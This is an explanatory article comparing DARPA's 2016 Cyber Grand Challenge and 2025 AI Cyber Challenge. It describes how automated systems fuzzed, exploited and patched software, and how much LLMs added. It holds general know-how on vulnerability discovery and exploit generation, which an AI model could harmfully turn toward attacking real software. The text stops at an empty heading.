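# Was DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge a step change from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge?

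## The 2016 contest and how Mayhem and Mechanical Phish worked

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has twice run a contest for machines that find and repair security flaws in software with no human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) held its final in Las Vegas in August 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to August 2025 and narrowed 42 teams to seven finalists. *SoK* (2026), a study of the later contest, calls it a "spiritual successor" to the first. Unlike the 2016 entrants, the 2025 entrants had large language models (LLMs), which emerged between the two contests. These are AI models trained on text and code that can read a program and write inputs or repairs for it. How much of an advance they produced depends on how capable the 2016 machines already were.

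The entrants in both contests were cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). A CRS looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. It then has to prove that they are real and produce a patch, a change to the program that should remove the flaw without breaking anything else. In 2016 the CRSs worked on binaries, which are compiled programs that a computer can run but that don't include the programmer's readable source code.

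### Seven machines and 82 programs

More than 100 teams signed up for the CGC, and seven reached the final after a 24-hour qualifying round on 131 programs. One was ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, with a system called Mayhem. Another was Shellphish, a hacking team from the security lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a system called Mechanical Phish. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores between them and cut the machines off from the teams. The final lasted a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Shellphish counted 95 rounds, and the organisers counted 96.

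The machines faced 82 "challenge sets", each a small network service written for the contest with flaws planted in it. Some of these services consisted of several programs working together. The 2016 final therefore had no zero-days, which are vulnerabilities in real software that its maintainers do not know about.

The teams played capture the flag, a game that human hackers also play, in which each team defends its own copies of the programs and attacks everyone else's. In each round a CRS could submit attacks on its rivals and patched replacements for its own programs, and DARPA's referee ran both. The referee also gave every patched program to the other six teams, who could attack it again if the patch was weak.

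An attack took the form of a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that shows a flaw is real. In the final, a PoV had to work as an exploit in one of two ways. It could crash the program in a way that put agreed values into the processor's registers, which represented taking control of the machine, or it could extract four consecutive bytes from a secret region of memory, which represented data theft. The qualifying round had required only a crash, and the 2025 contest returned to something close to that.

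All of this ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs deal with the outside world through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as send data or open a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE had seven: stop, send, receive, wait for data, take memory, give memory back, and get random numbers. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) notes that DECREE had no threads, signals or shared memory. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* (2016) adds that programs could not open files, and that the same program always behaved the same way when given the same input and starting conditions.

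DECREE's limit of seven system calls mattered a great deal for symbolic execution, one of the two main techniques in the contest. Symbolic execution emulates a program instead of simply running it, and somebody has to write the emulator a model of what each system call does. Writing seven models is manageable, but *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a later article by the Shellphish team, describes the same job for a modern operating system as tedious engineering, and says that DARPA greatly lowered the barrier to entry by removing it. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team's first full account of the contest, published in Phrack, reports that many members thought DECREE was the biggest single factor that made the CGC possible with the technology of the day.

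### The scoring rule

For each program in each round, a CRS earned the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100. It fell if a patch broke some of the program's functions or added more than about 5% to its running time or memory use. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the CRS's copy in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose towards 2 with the share of the six rivals that the CRS exploited.

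If a CRS's copy of a program worked perfectly (100), no rival exploited it (2), and the CRS broke into two of its six rivals (1 + 2/6, or 1.33), the CRS earned 100 × 2 × 1.33, or about 267 points. If one rival had broken in, it would have earned 133. A CRS that did nothing earned 200 on a program that nobody could exploit. A CRS that had just submitted a patch earned zero for that program for one round, because the referee took the program offline while rivals had a chance to inspect the replacement. The organisers meant this to mimic the effect of downtime in real life.

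Because of that zero, patching a program that nobody was attacking lost 200 points, and each later round in which the patch stopped a successful attack regained only 100. A precautionary patch therefore raised the total score only if it prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks, and a CRS had to guess whether those attacks would come.

### Mechanical Phish, step by step

Mechanical Phish began with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Its fuzzer was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool that every finalist used, according to Phrack. AFL records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes, keeps the inputs that cause a new jump, and mutates those further. This lets it reach deeper into the program without any information about what the program is for.

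AFL gets stuck on exact comparisons. Suppose a program reads four bytes and continues only if they match one particular value, called a "magic number". Four bytes can take 2³² values, so a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. AFL also cannot approach the value gradually, because every wrong guess sends the program down the same path, however close it is.

Symbolic execution handles this case easily. It treats the input as an unknown, x, and follows the program while collecting the conditions that x has to meet. In an example from *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), the program compares x with a number contained in the binary, so the condition is x = 0x0123ABCD. A constraint solver, a tool that finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, returns that number.

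Symbolic execution struggles with programs that have many branches, because each branch can go two ways and the possibilities multiply. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters and fails when exactly 25 of them are the letter B. A hundred yes-or-no comparisons produce 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far more than any computer can work through. AFL works better on this program because it tracks only how often the comparison succeeds, not where in the input the Bs are.

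Shellphish therefore combined the two in a tool called Driller. AFL runs until it has made a set number of mutations without reaching anything new. Then angr, the lab's symbolic execution tool, follows only the paths taken by the inputs AFL has kept, which avoids the explosion. At every branch, it checks whether the other side leads to code AFL has never reached. If so, the solver produces an input that goes there, AFL starts mutating that input, and the cycle repeats.

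For example, one of the qualifying programs models electrical circuits, and its main loop expects a number that selects a mode, 13980 for one and 809110 for the other. AFL stalled almost immediately, after reaching 58 blocks of code. angr supplied both numbers, but AFL soon stalled again at another check. After a second round of solving, AFL reached 271 more blocks. A third round let it reach another 74, where the program checks the exact specifications of circuit components, and Driller found a crash after about two and a quarter hours.

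Across 126 of the qualifying programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, the free fuzzer AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. Driller's total matched the best team's in the qualifying round, though Shellphish had extra time to refine the tool. The gain over AFL was modest. AFL stalled on 41 programs, and angr found a way forward in only 13 of them.

Mechanical Phish then had to turn a crash into a working proof. It worked out which bytes of the input controlled which registers and memory at the moment of the crash, without analyzing why the program had crashed. It did this either by changing one byte at a time or by using angr to track the input through the program as formulas. It then tried a fixed list of known exploitation techniques, using a solver to look for an input that fitted one of them. A separate tool looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing. Shoshitaishvili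 and colleagues later judged this "bag of techniques" too limited. A human attacker often steers a program into a convenient state before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish couldn't do this, so it depended on the fuzzer's crash occurring with the right state already in place.

On defence, Mechanical Phish left the flaw in place but made it harder to exploit. It disassembled the binary, added general protections and reassembled it, a practice known as hardening. One protection scrambled the return addresses that attackers commonly try to overwrite. Another stopped the program from sending out any four consecutive bytes of the secret memory. Shellphish had also planned targeted repairs, but was short of people and worried about the downsides of replacing the same program several times.

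The organisers had instead wanted to reward repair of the actual flaw, and they designed the availability score partly to penalise blanket protections, according to *House Rules*, their account of the scoring (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). But the programs were much smaller than most real network services, so small that even one extra page of memory could ruin a score. To compensate, the organisers padded every program with a PDF file and a pointless computation over it. Teams could learn in testing that the padding was safe to remove, and removing it offset the overhead of hardening. Shellphish also optimised the programs' slow code, and its patches often caused no loss of performance.

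### Where Mayhem differed

Mayhem grew out of a Carnegie Mellon research system that used symbolic execution to search binaries for exploitable bugs. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes that system, which attached a working exploit to every report. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports that the company then spent thousands of hours over two years extending it for the CGC, with much of the effort going into the symbolic executor at its core.

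By the final, however, Mayhem also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, so two teams that had started with different approaches were finding bugs in much the same way. Brumley (2018), who co-founded ForAllSecure, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that looking for the single best technique had turned out to be a mistake. He reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. The split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, because the symbolic executor often reached a promising stretch of code and passed it to the fuzzer, and the bugs found there were counted as the fuzzer's.

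Mayhem and Mechanical Phish differed mainly in defence. Both hardened binaries, but when Mayhem found a particular bug, it also rewrote that part of the code to add safety checks. As soon as it received a program, it began generating regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything, and it ran each candidate patch against them. It then decided whether to field a patch at all, because one that slowed the program by 5% might be worse than the bug unless somebody seemed to be attacking.

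Mechanical Phish checked only whether a patched program crashed on a handful of trivial inputs, and its rule was to patch every program once, as early as possible. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down too much. Mayhem patched only ten programs in the final.

### Who won, and what they exploited

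The scores, and Shellphish's count of the programs involved, were as follows.

| System (team) | Final score | Programs it exploited | Its own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
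| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mayhem took the $2 million first prize even though it was offline for most of the second half. *CGC Wrapup Video* (Nighswander, 2017), a mailing-list post by a member of the Mayhem team, dates the start of the trouble to around round 30. Mayhem made its last successful attack in round 49. The failure did little harm because an idle machine still collected points for every program that nobody exploited.

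Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other system and lost flags on the fewest, yet came third. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime from its patching, more than the gap to first place. Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies. It would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched a program only after launching an exploit against it, and come second with 267,065 if it had never patched. A system that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, enough for third place.

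Shellphish calculated the last figure by assuming that any exploit used against any team would also have hit the idle system, in that round and every later one. This assumption counts against the idle system, but the estimate could still be too favourable to it if some teams held exploits back because their opponents had already patched. Shellphish thought this unlikely to have happened often, given how little Mayhem patched. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which machine was best at finding and fixing flaws. Xandra, for example, came second with exploits for just four programs.

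By the organisers' own count, reported by Price and colleagues, competitors proved only 20 of the 82 challenge sets vulnerable, so all seven machines together failed to exploit about three-quarters of the programs. Shellphish had expected about 70% to be exploited, the same share that teams crashed in the qualifying round, and chose its damaging patching strategy on that basis.

Faulty engineering caused some of the shortfall. Nighswander half-jokingly blamed the shortfall on Mayhem's breakdown. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries, but a stray line of code and some scheduling faults helped limit it to 15 working exploits. The count of 20 therefore understates how many flaws the machines found, because it includes only those they could turn into exploits on the day, which is harder than producing a crash.

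### Against people, and against real software

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the final. Mike Walker, who ran the CGC for DARPA, predicted that Mayhem would come last (DARPA (2016) published the forecast with the results), and it did. According to Brumley, Mayhem finished fifteenth with 72,047 points, while the team just above it had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. On two of the three days, Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams.

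That is a respectable result, but the conditions favoured Mayhem. The DEF CON organisers had copied the CGC's format so that its winner could take part, which meant Mayhem did not have to deal with an ordinary operating system. If they also copied the scoring, idle programs earned points, and Mayhem's score, 63% of the winner's, overstates how close it came to the best humans.

Brumley credits Mayhem with precision and brute force. In one program, he says, the human team suspected a flaw in a line of code but could not exploit it, while Mayhem could. The humans were better at abstraction, at sensing where to look, and at inventing kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into Mayhem.

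Shellphish, which had qualified for DEF CON as a human team, let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. The machine used the inputs people typed while exploring a program as starting points for its own search. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish working this way, and many times it reached flaws deep in a program that it could not have reached without inputs from someone who understood what the program was for.

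The evidence from the time is mixed on whether any of this would carry over to ordinary software. Brumley describes a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave an attacker a command line. Mayhem could therefore already find bugs in real programs cheaply, at 28 cents each. But it produced exploits for fewer than 2% of those bugs, and Brumley mentions no patches.

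In 2018, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared the CGC systems to the cars in DARPA's first self-driving race, which took place in the desert. They expected the prototypes to struggle with real-world software as much as those cars would in a city. Their patching method, which took a binary apart and put it back together, had worked because the contest's programs were self-contained, mostly unoptimised and small next to a browser or a word processor. They did not expect satisfactory results on large, complex programs.

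## The 2025 contest and how its finalists worked

DARPA used the kind of software in the AIxCC final that Shellphish had expected the 2016 machines to struggle with. The seven finalists' systems worked on 24 real open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from a library for reading photo metadata, with about 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

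### The challenges

The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. For each project, OSS-Fuzz holds build instructions and one or more harnesses, which are small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the software. The organisers turned the projects into 48 scored challenges and planted 63 vulnerabilities in them. According to *SoK*, the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that an LLM could not recall the answer from its training data.

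In 16 challenges, a cyber reasoning system (CRS) had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a project and a change to its code, and had six hours to find any flaw that the change introduced or exposed. These 32 challenges contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws, and the changes were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines. A CRS also scored for finding zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. Eight of the 32 changes contained no planted flaw, so the only way to earn points for finding bugs there was to find a zero-day.

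The final lasted about 143 hours. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's account of its system, reports that as many as eight challenges ran at once. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial LLMs. Teams lost all access to their systems when the round opened. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching software, notes that a single failure could therefore stop a system permanently.

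### How the scoring favoured repair

In 2016 a patch could easily lose a CRS more points than it saved. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) made a patch the most valuable single item, worth 6 points, compared with 2 for a PoV. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, like those from automated code checkers. Five were false, and a CRS earned 1 point for each report it judged correctly. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline.

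A CRS could also submit a "bundle" to mark a particular proof, patch or report as concerning the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points if it included one of the organisers' reports. A bundle could therefore earn up to 7 points if correct, or lose up to 7 if wrong. A CRS that immediately proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the two would earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, or 9 if it did all this halfway through the allotted time.

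The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the CRS's submissions that were correct. The factor barely reduced the score of a CRS that was right 90% of the time. It took away 6% of the points at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not count as errors, but repeated patches did.

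A PoV only had to make the program crash reliably when a harness passed it in as input. The programs contained sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it does something illegal, such as reading memory it has already freed. As a result, many flaws that would otherwise have caused no visible failure showed up as crashes.

Patches faced a stricter test than in 2016. The patched program had to build, pass the project's functional tests, and withstand every proof of that flaw from any team or the organisers. People reviewed the patches afterwards. DARPA ruled out repairs that hid a flaw instead of fixing it, such as dealing with a bug that frees the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory. The hardening that Mechanical Phish used in 2016, which left flaws in place, would have gone against the spirit of these rules.

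### Two ways to find a bug

Most finalists still used fuzzing, with LLMs supplying better inputs. In 2016, Driller used a constraint solver when the fuzzer AFL got stuck. In 2025, six of the seven systems used an LLM to write inputs. The LLM reads the harness and the surrounding code, determines what kind of input the program expects, and writes a short Python script to generate it. The fuzzer then mutates the results. Four of the systems also identified code the fuzzer had not reached and had the LLM write inputs intended to reach it.

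A solver returns a value that satisfies exact equations, whereas an LLM's output is an informed guess. But because the LLM was trained on many PDF files and web addresses, it can often produce a well-formed one without working through every check in the program. Of the seven systems, only the winner still combined fuzzing with a form of symbolic execution, the technique ForAllSecure had put so much effort into before 2016.

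The other approach relies more on the LLM, using agents, which are LLMs that can search code, run programs, look at the results and try again. The system first collects pieces of code that look suspicious and discards the unlikely ones. An agent then writes an input meant to trigger the suspected flaw, runs the program on it, and uses a debugger or the program's logs to see how far the input got. Three teams split this between two agents, one to find an input that reached the suspect code and another to make the code crash.

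Five teams used both approaches and passed material between them. An agent's failed attempt often makes a good starting point for a fuzzer, because it may get most of the way to the flaw. Theori, the company that came third, found that its fuzzer sometimes used such an attempt to crash the program before the agent could (Theori, 2025).

Patching worked in much the same way in all seven systems. An LLM read the crash report, searched the code for the cause and wrote a change. The system then built the changed program and ran the proof again, and most systems also ran the project's own tests. If any of these steps failed, the LLM received the error and tried again. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, calls a patch that passes these checks only "likely correct", since it might stop the crash without repairing the fault, for example by wrapping a whole Java program in code that catches every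 error.

### Atlantis

Team Atlanta had researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities. They built their system, Atlantis, on the principle that any method was worth including if it found something the others missed. For each challenge, a manager program built the software, divided the budget and started two bug-finding systems side by side. One specialised in the challenge's language, and the other, Atlantis-Multilang, handled both C and Java.

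The C specialist ran three general-purpose fuzzers that exchanged useful inputs, because each did well on different programs. The Java specialist started from calls that an attacker could exploit, such as one that runs a system command, and looked for ways to reach them. Multilang had six ways of generating inputs, with varying amounts of help from LLMs. In one, an LLM wrote a formal description of the input format, from which the system could generate any number of valid inputs. According to Kim and colleagues, whose logs are incomplete, Multilang produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the contest's automatic check.

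Atlantis also had eight patching agents. The team wrote six of them and took the other two from the open-source coding tools Aider and SWE-Agent. Atlantis stopped trying to patch a flaw as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed its checks. It submitted patches only for flaws it had already proved.

### Buttercup

Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, chose to include much less in its system, Buttercup. The company broke the work into fixed steps and used LLMs only where conventional tools fell short. Buttercup searched for bugs without first listing suspicious code. Standard fuzzers for C and Java did most of the searching, and LLMs wrote Python programs that generated inputs.

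Buttercup used four agents in a set order for each repair. The first diagnosed the cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch, and the fourth studied any failure and advised the others on what to change. Its designers avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed mid-priced ones would be good enough if the tasks were small and clear. Buttercup still spent $21,100 on about 614,000 model queries, more than it spent on computing and more than any other team except Team Atlanta spent on models.

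### RoboDuck

Theori's team included people who had worked on Mayhem, but RoboDuck's design differed more from Mayhem's than most of its rivals' designs did. Theori wanted LLMs to do every part of the job, with fuzzing as a backup, partly because the system would then improve whenever the models did.

RoboDuck started with a very large number of possible bugs. Some came from Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it, and about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms under Theori's criteria. Others came from LLMs that read the project one function, or a few files, at a time. An LLM then rated each report as likely or unlikely, and RoboDuck used the probability the model gave to each answer as a score. Scoring cost about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent examined only the highest-scoring 20%, or fewer if the budget ran out, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, the two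 stages would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

For each bug that survived, RoboDuck tried to write a proof. An agent first wrote and tested an "input encoder", a function that turned meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the raw bytes that the harness expected. Three agents running on different LLMs then used the encoder to attack the bug, and when one succeeded, the others were stopped. RoboDuck started patching at the same time, before confirming that the bug was real. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, reports that RoboDuck allowed at most two speculative patches for every one backed by a proof.

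*SoK* examined the code of all seven systems and found that five had agents that used LLMs to write proofs directly. When Theori published its design, it wrongly believed that no other team had done this.

### Artiphishell

Shellphish now included researchers from Arizona State and Purdue as well as Santa Barbara. Its new system, Artiphishell, had 53 components and covered more techniques than any other entry. Like Mechanical Phish, it relied heavily on fuzzing, but it used LLMs to get the fuzzer past obstacles.

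Grammar Guy, a component of Artiphishell, had an LLM write a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid inputs. It then checked which parts of the program those inputs had failed to reach and had the LLM revise the grammar. Artiphishell was also the only system in which LLMs annotated the program to tell the fuzzer which internal values mattered. These annotations let the fuzzer detect progress that AFL would have missed because it caused no new jump in the code.

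The biggest change from 2016 was in patching. Mechanical Phish had applied general protections as early as possible, while Artiphishell looked for the cause of each crash and used two different LLM patchers to write repairs. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether it could still break it, and waited at least an hour before choosing which patches to submit, even though patches lost value over time. Artiphishell spent only $2,900 of its $50,000 LLM allowance, and the team later found that it had set the budget incorrectly.

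### The results

In the table below, the scores and spending come from *SoK*, and the number of flaws each system proved comes from Kim and colleagues. The number of accepted patches is calculated from *SoK*'s submission counts and accuracy rates.

| System (team) | Final score | Flaws proved | Patches accepted | Computing | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
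| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 |

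Atlantis won clearly, but the order below it depended on more than finding and fixing flaws, as in 2016. RoboDuck proved more flaws than Buttercup and had one more patch accepted, but finished 8.7 points behind it because it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions. BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis but lost most of its patches because of a fault in its submission code.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Andrew Carney, AIxCC's program manager, put the number of planted flaws at 70 in his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, for rates of 77% found and 61% patched. The organisers later determined that there had been only 63, and DARPA corrected its announcement, raising the rates to 86% and 68%. Some accounts, including one by the ACTION AI Institute, a research group linked to Shellphish, still give 77%.

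The systems patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they identified. DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), wrongly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

The number of zero-days also depends on the source. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Twelve were in Java projects and six were in C projects, including one that the maintainers had found and fixed independently. *SoK* counts 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. Its figures are probably better, because it draws on the complete competition database and appeared after DARPA had begun reporting the flaws to maintainers. By either count, the systems found real flaws in software that people use, which the 2016 final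 could not have shown.

### What $152 bought

DARPA also announced that the average cost per "competition task" was about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The machines did not find flaws for $152 each, though readers could infer that from the comparison.

Carney defines DARPA's figure of $152 per task as the cost of a successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle, so one flaw could count as several tasks. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. *SoK* lists only 590 submissions of all four kinds after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's figure therefore probably includes duplicates. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

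Dividing the same $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw, or about $5,000 if the 18 zero-days are included. These figures overstate what one user would pay, because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. RoboDuck spent about $940 for each flaw it proved, Buttercup about $1,400 and Atlantis about $2,400. These amounts are within the range of bug bounties, but they leave out the cost of building the systems, for which DARPA had given each finalist $2 million.

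### The two contests side by side

| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| What the CRS received | Binaries | C or Java source code, build instructions and harnesses |
| Environment | DECREE, with seven system calls | Real projects, packaged by OSS-Fuzz |
| Program size | Small services written for the contest | 16,000 to 4.9 million lines |
| Proof | A working exploit | A reproducible crash |
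| Patch | A replacement binary; general hardening allowed | A source-code repair that keeps the program's functions |
| Opponents | Six rivals attacking each program | No attacks, but rivals' proofs tested each patch |
| Running time | A little over nine hours | About 143 hours, with 6 or 12 hours per challenge |
| Resources per team | 64 servers with 1,280 cores | Up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of LLM credit |

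The 2025 task was much harder because it used real software, which was too large for many exhaustive methods and came with complicated file formats, large build systems and two very different languages. Repair was also harder, because a machine had to find the cause of a flaw and change the source code without breaking anything. In 2016 it could protect a program without identifying what was wrong with it.

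Other changes made the task easier. Source code shows a program's structure and often its purpose, much of which is lost when it is compiled into a binary. The harnesses specified where each CRS should send its inputs, and Theori thought that even building so many projects automatically was possible only because OSS-Fuzz had already packaged them. The organisers provided no harnesses for five challenges and did not score them. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, they also identified the code change for the CRS to inspect. Most importantly, the CRS did not have to turn a crash into an exploit, a step at which Mechanical Phish had failed for more than half of its promising crashes.

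The 2025 machines also had far more computing power. Team Atlanta planned to use about 1,500 cores for each 12-hour challenge and 3,000 for each six-hour one, which is about 18,000 core-hours per challenge. A finalist in 2016 had about 12,000 core-hours for the entire contest.

Because of these differences, the 54 of 63 flaws found in 2025 can't be compared directly with the 20 of 82 challenge sets exploited in 2016. The CGC's qualifying round is a closer match because a crash was enough there too, and the teams together crashed about 70% of the programs. The 86% for 2025 counts individual flaws rather than programs, and many more teams took part in the qualifying round. Even so, the share of targets the machines could crash seems to have risen only moderately. The targets themselves changed more, from small programs written for a contest to software in everyday use.

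## What the language models added, as far as it has been measured

Nobody seems to have rerun a finalist's system without its LLM, which would be the simplest way to measure what LLMs contributed in 2025. The closest substitute is an experiment in *SoK*, which Cen Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in August 2026. They ran simple methods on the final's 63 planted flaws and compared the results with the finalists' results.

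Zhang and several co-authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest. Others came from two more finalist teams and from Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA. These connections gave them access to the full competition database, but members of the winning team were also judging why their rivals fell behind.

### How far fuzzing got on its own

To test bug finding, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without an LLM, on 16 cores for up to six hours per harness. They did this three times and counted each flaw that at least one run triggered. The last column below follows by subtraction.

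| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by finalists | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone found 54% of the flaws, compared with 86% for the seven finalists together. It did well in C partly because the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger. Three projects (Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd) contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, and the organisers meant those 21 mainly to test whether a system could repair flaws and tell similar ones apart. Java was harder for fuzzers because the programs expected inputs in stricter formats, such as XML, and OSS-Fuzz supplied poorer starting examples. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

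The 34 flaws don't show what the 2016 machines would have found, because fuzzers improved between the contests without any help from LLMs. Atlantis used AFL++, a 2020 successor to the fuzzer that every 2016 finalist used, and LibAFL, a 2022 toolkit for building fuzzers.

The finalists probably found most of the other 22 flaws because of LLMs. Every finalist except Lacrosse found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain each found several, even though they had little for finding bugs beyond ordinary fuzzing and LLMs.

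But the finalists had other advantages. Five started with useful inputs they had collected before the contest. They could also have had much more computing power. The baseline used at most 96 core-hours per harness in each run, so a challenge with ten harnesses would get at most 960, while the plan for Atlantis was to use about 18,000 per challenge. Zhang and colleagues accept that longer runs, a different fuzzer or the teams' private inputs might have raised the baseline.

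Trail of Bits (2025) called LLMs "money well-spent", noting that the top two teams had spent the most on them. But spending did not correspond to the number of flaws found. BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis while spending about 4% as much on LLMs. BugBuster found bugs mostly through large-scale fuzzing, according to team member lkmidas in *Two-year Recap* (2025). LLMs wrote some of the starting inputs, and the rest came from a library of inputs that had triggered old bugs in other projects.

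LLMs seem to have helped most where fuzzing was weakest. Atlantis and BugBuster, which both invested heavily in fuzzing, earned the most points for proofs in C, with 52.6 and 49.1. The two systems that relied most on LLMs, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, led in Java with 31.6 and 29.7. RoboDuck came first there even though it scored little in the later part of the contest. Just before the results came out, lkmidas wrote that BugBuster's team had not expected an LLM-led approach to work and had been wrong.

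The winner's own logs show a smaller direct contribution from the LLMs. Kim and colleagues credit two LLM-based parts of Atlantis with 6.8% and 5.9% of its proofs. They warn that these figures omit indirect help, such as when a fuzzer turned an LLM's failed attempts into a crash.

### Where the models helped

Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in challenges that pointed to a recent code change. An LLM could read the change, work out what might go wrong and write an input to trigger it. Directed fuzzing, a conventional way to use such a hint, steers a fuzzer towards a chosen piece of code. Atlantis and BugBuster both used it, but in these challenges neither found a flaw that every system without it had missed. This makes it more likely that the LLMs' reading of the code led to the 15 finds.

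LLMs also helped with inputs that a program transforms before using them. An input could reach one planted flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for handling PDF files, only if part of the input was properly compressed. When a fuzzer changes a byte of compressed data, it usually corrupts the data. The program then rejects the input, and the fuzzer gets no sign that it was getting closer to the flaw. An LLM can recognize from the source code that the program will decompress the data, and it can write a short Python script that creates the content needed and compresses it with a standard library function.

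Symbolic execution, which solved the "magic number" problem in 2016, would probably have worked poorly here because it would have had to follow the input through the whole decompression routine, where the number of paths grows very quickly. The LLM doesn't need to solve for the compressed bytes because it can identify the function that produces them.

The seven flaws that neither fuzzing nor the finalists found show the limits of this approach. The two in C were both in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. To reach them, an input had to go through several encryption or scrambling steps, and if an LLM makes a small mistake in any step, the input doesn't reach the flaw. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the LLM check each step with a conventional tool.

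The other five were in Java. The clearest examples come from a PDFBox harness with six flaws that make the program run for too long or use too much memory. These failures look almost identical from the outside, so systems that grouped similar crashes treated several flaws as one. A fuzzer that had found an easy way to make the program hang also kept triggering the same hang and never reached the flaws beyond it.

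Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, considered the flaws planted in curl fairly straightforward. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), he suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. These flaws included the two that every finalist missed. Stenberg was judging how easy the flaws were to see in the code, but the finalists also had to construct an input that triggered them, which could be much harder.

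### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

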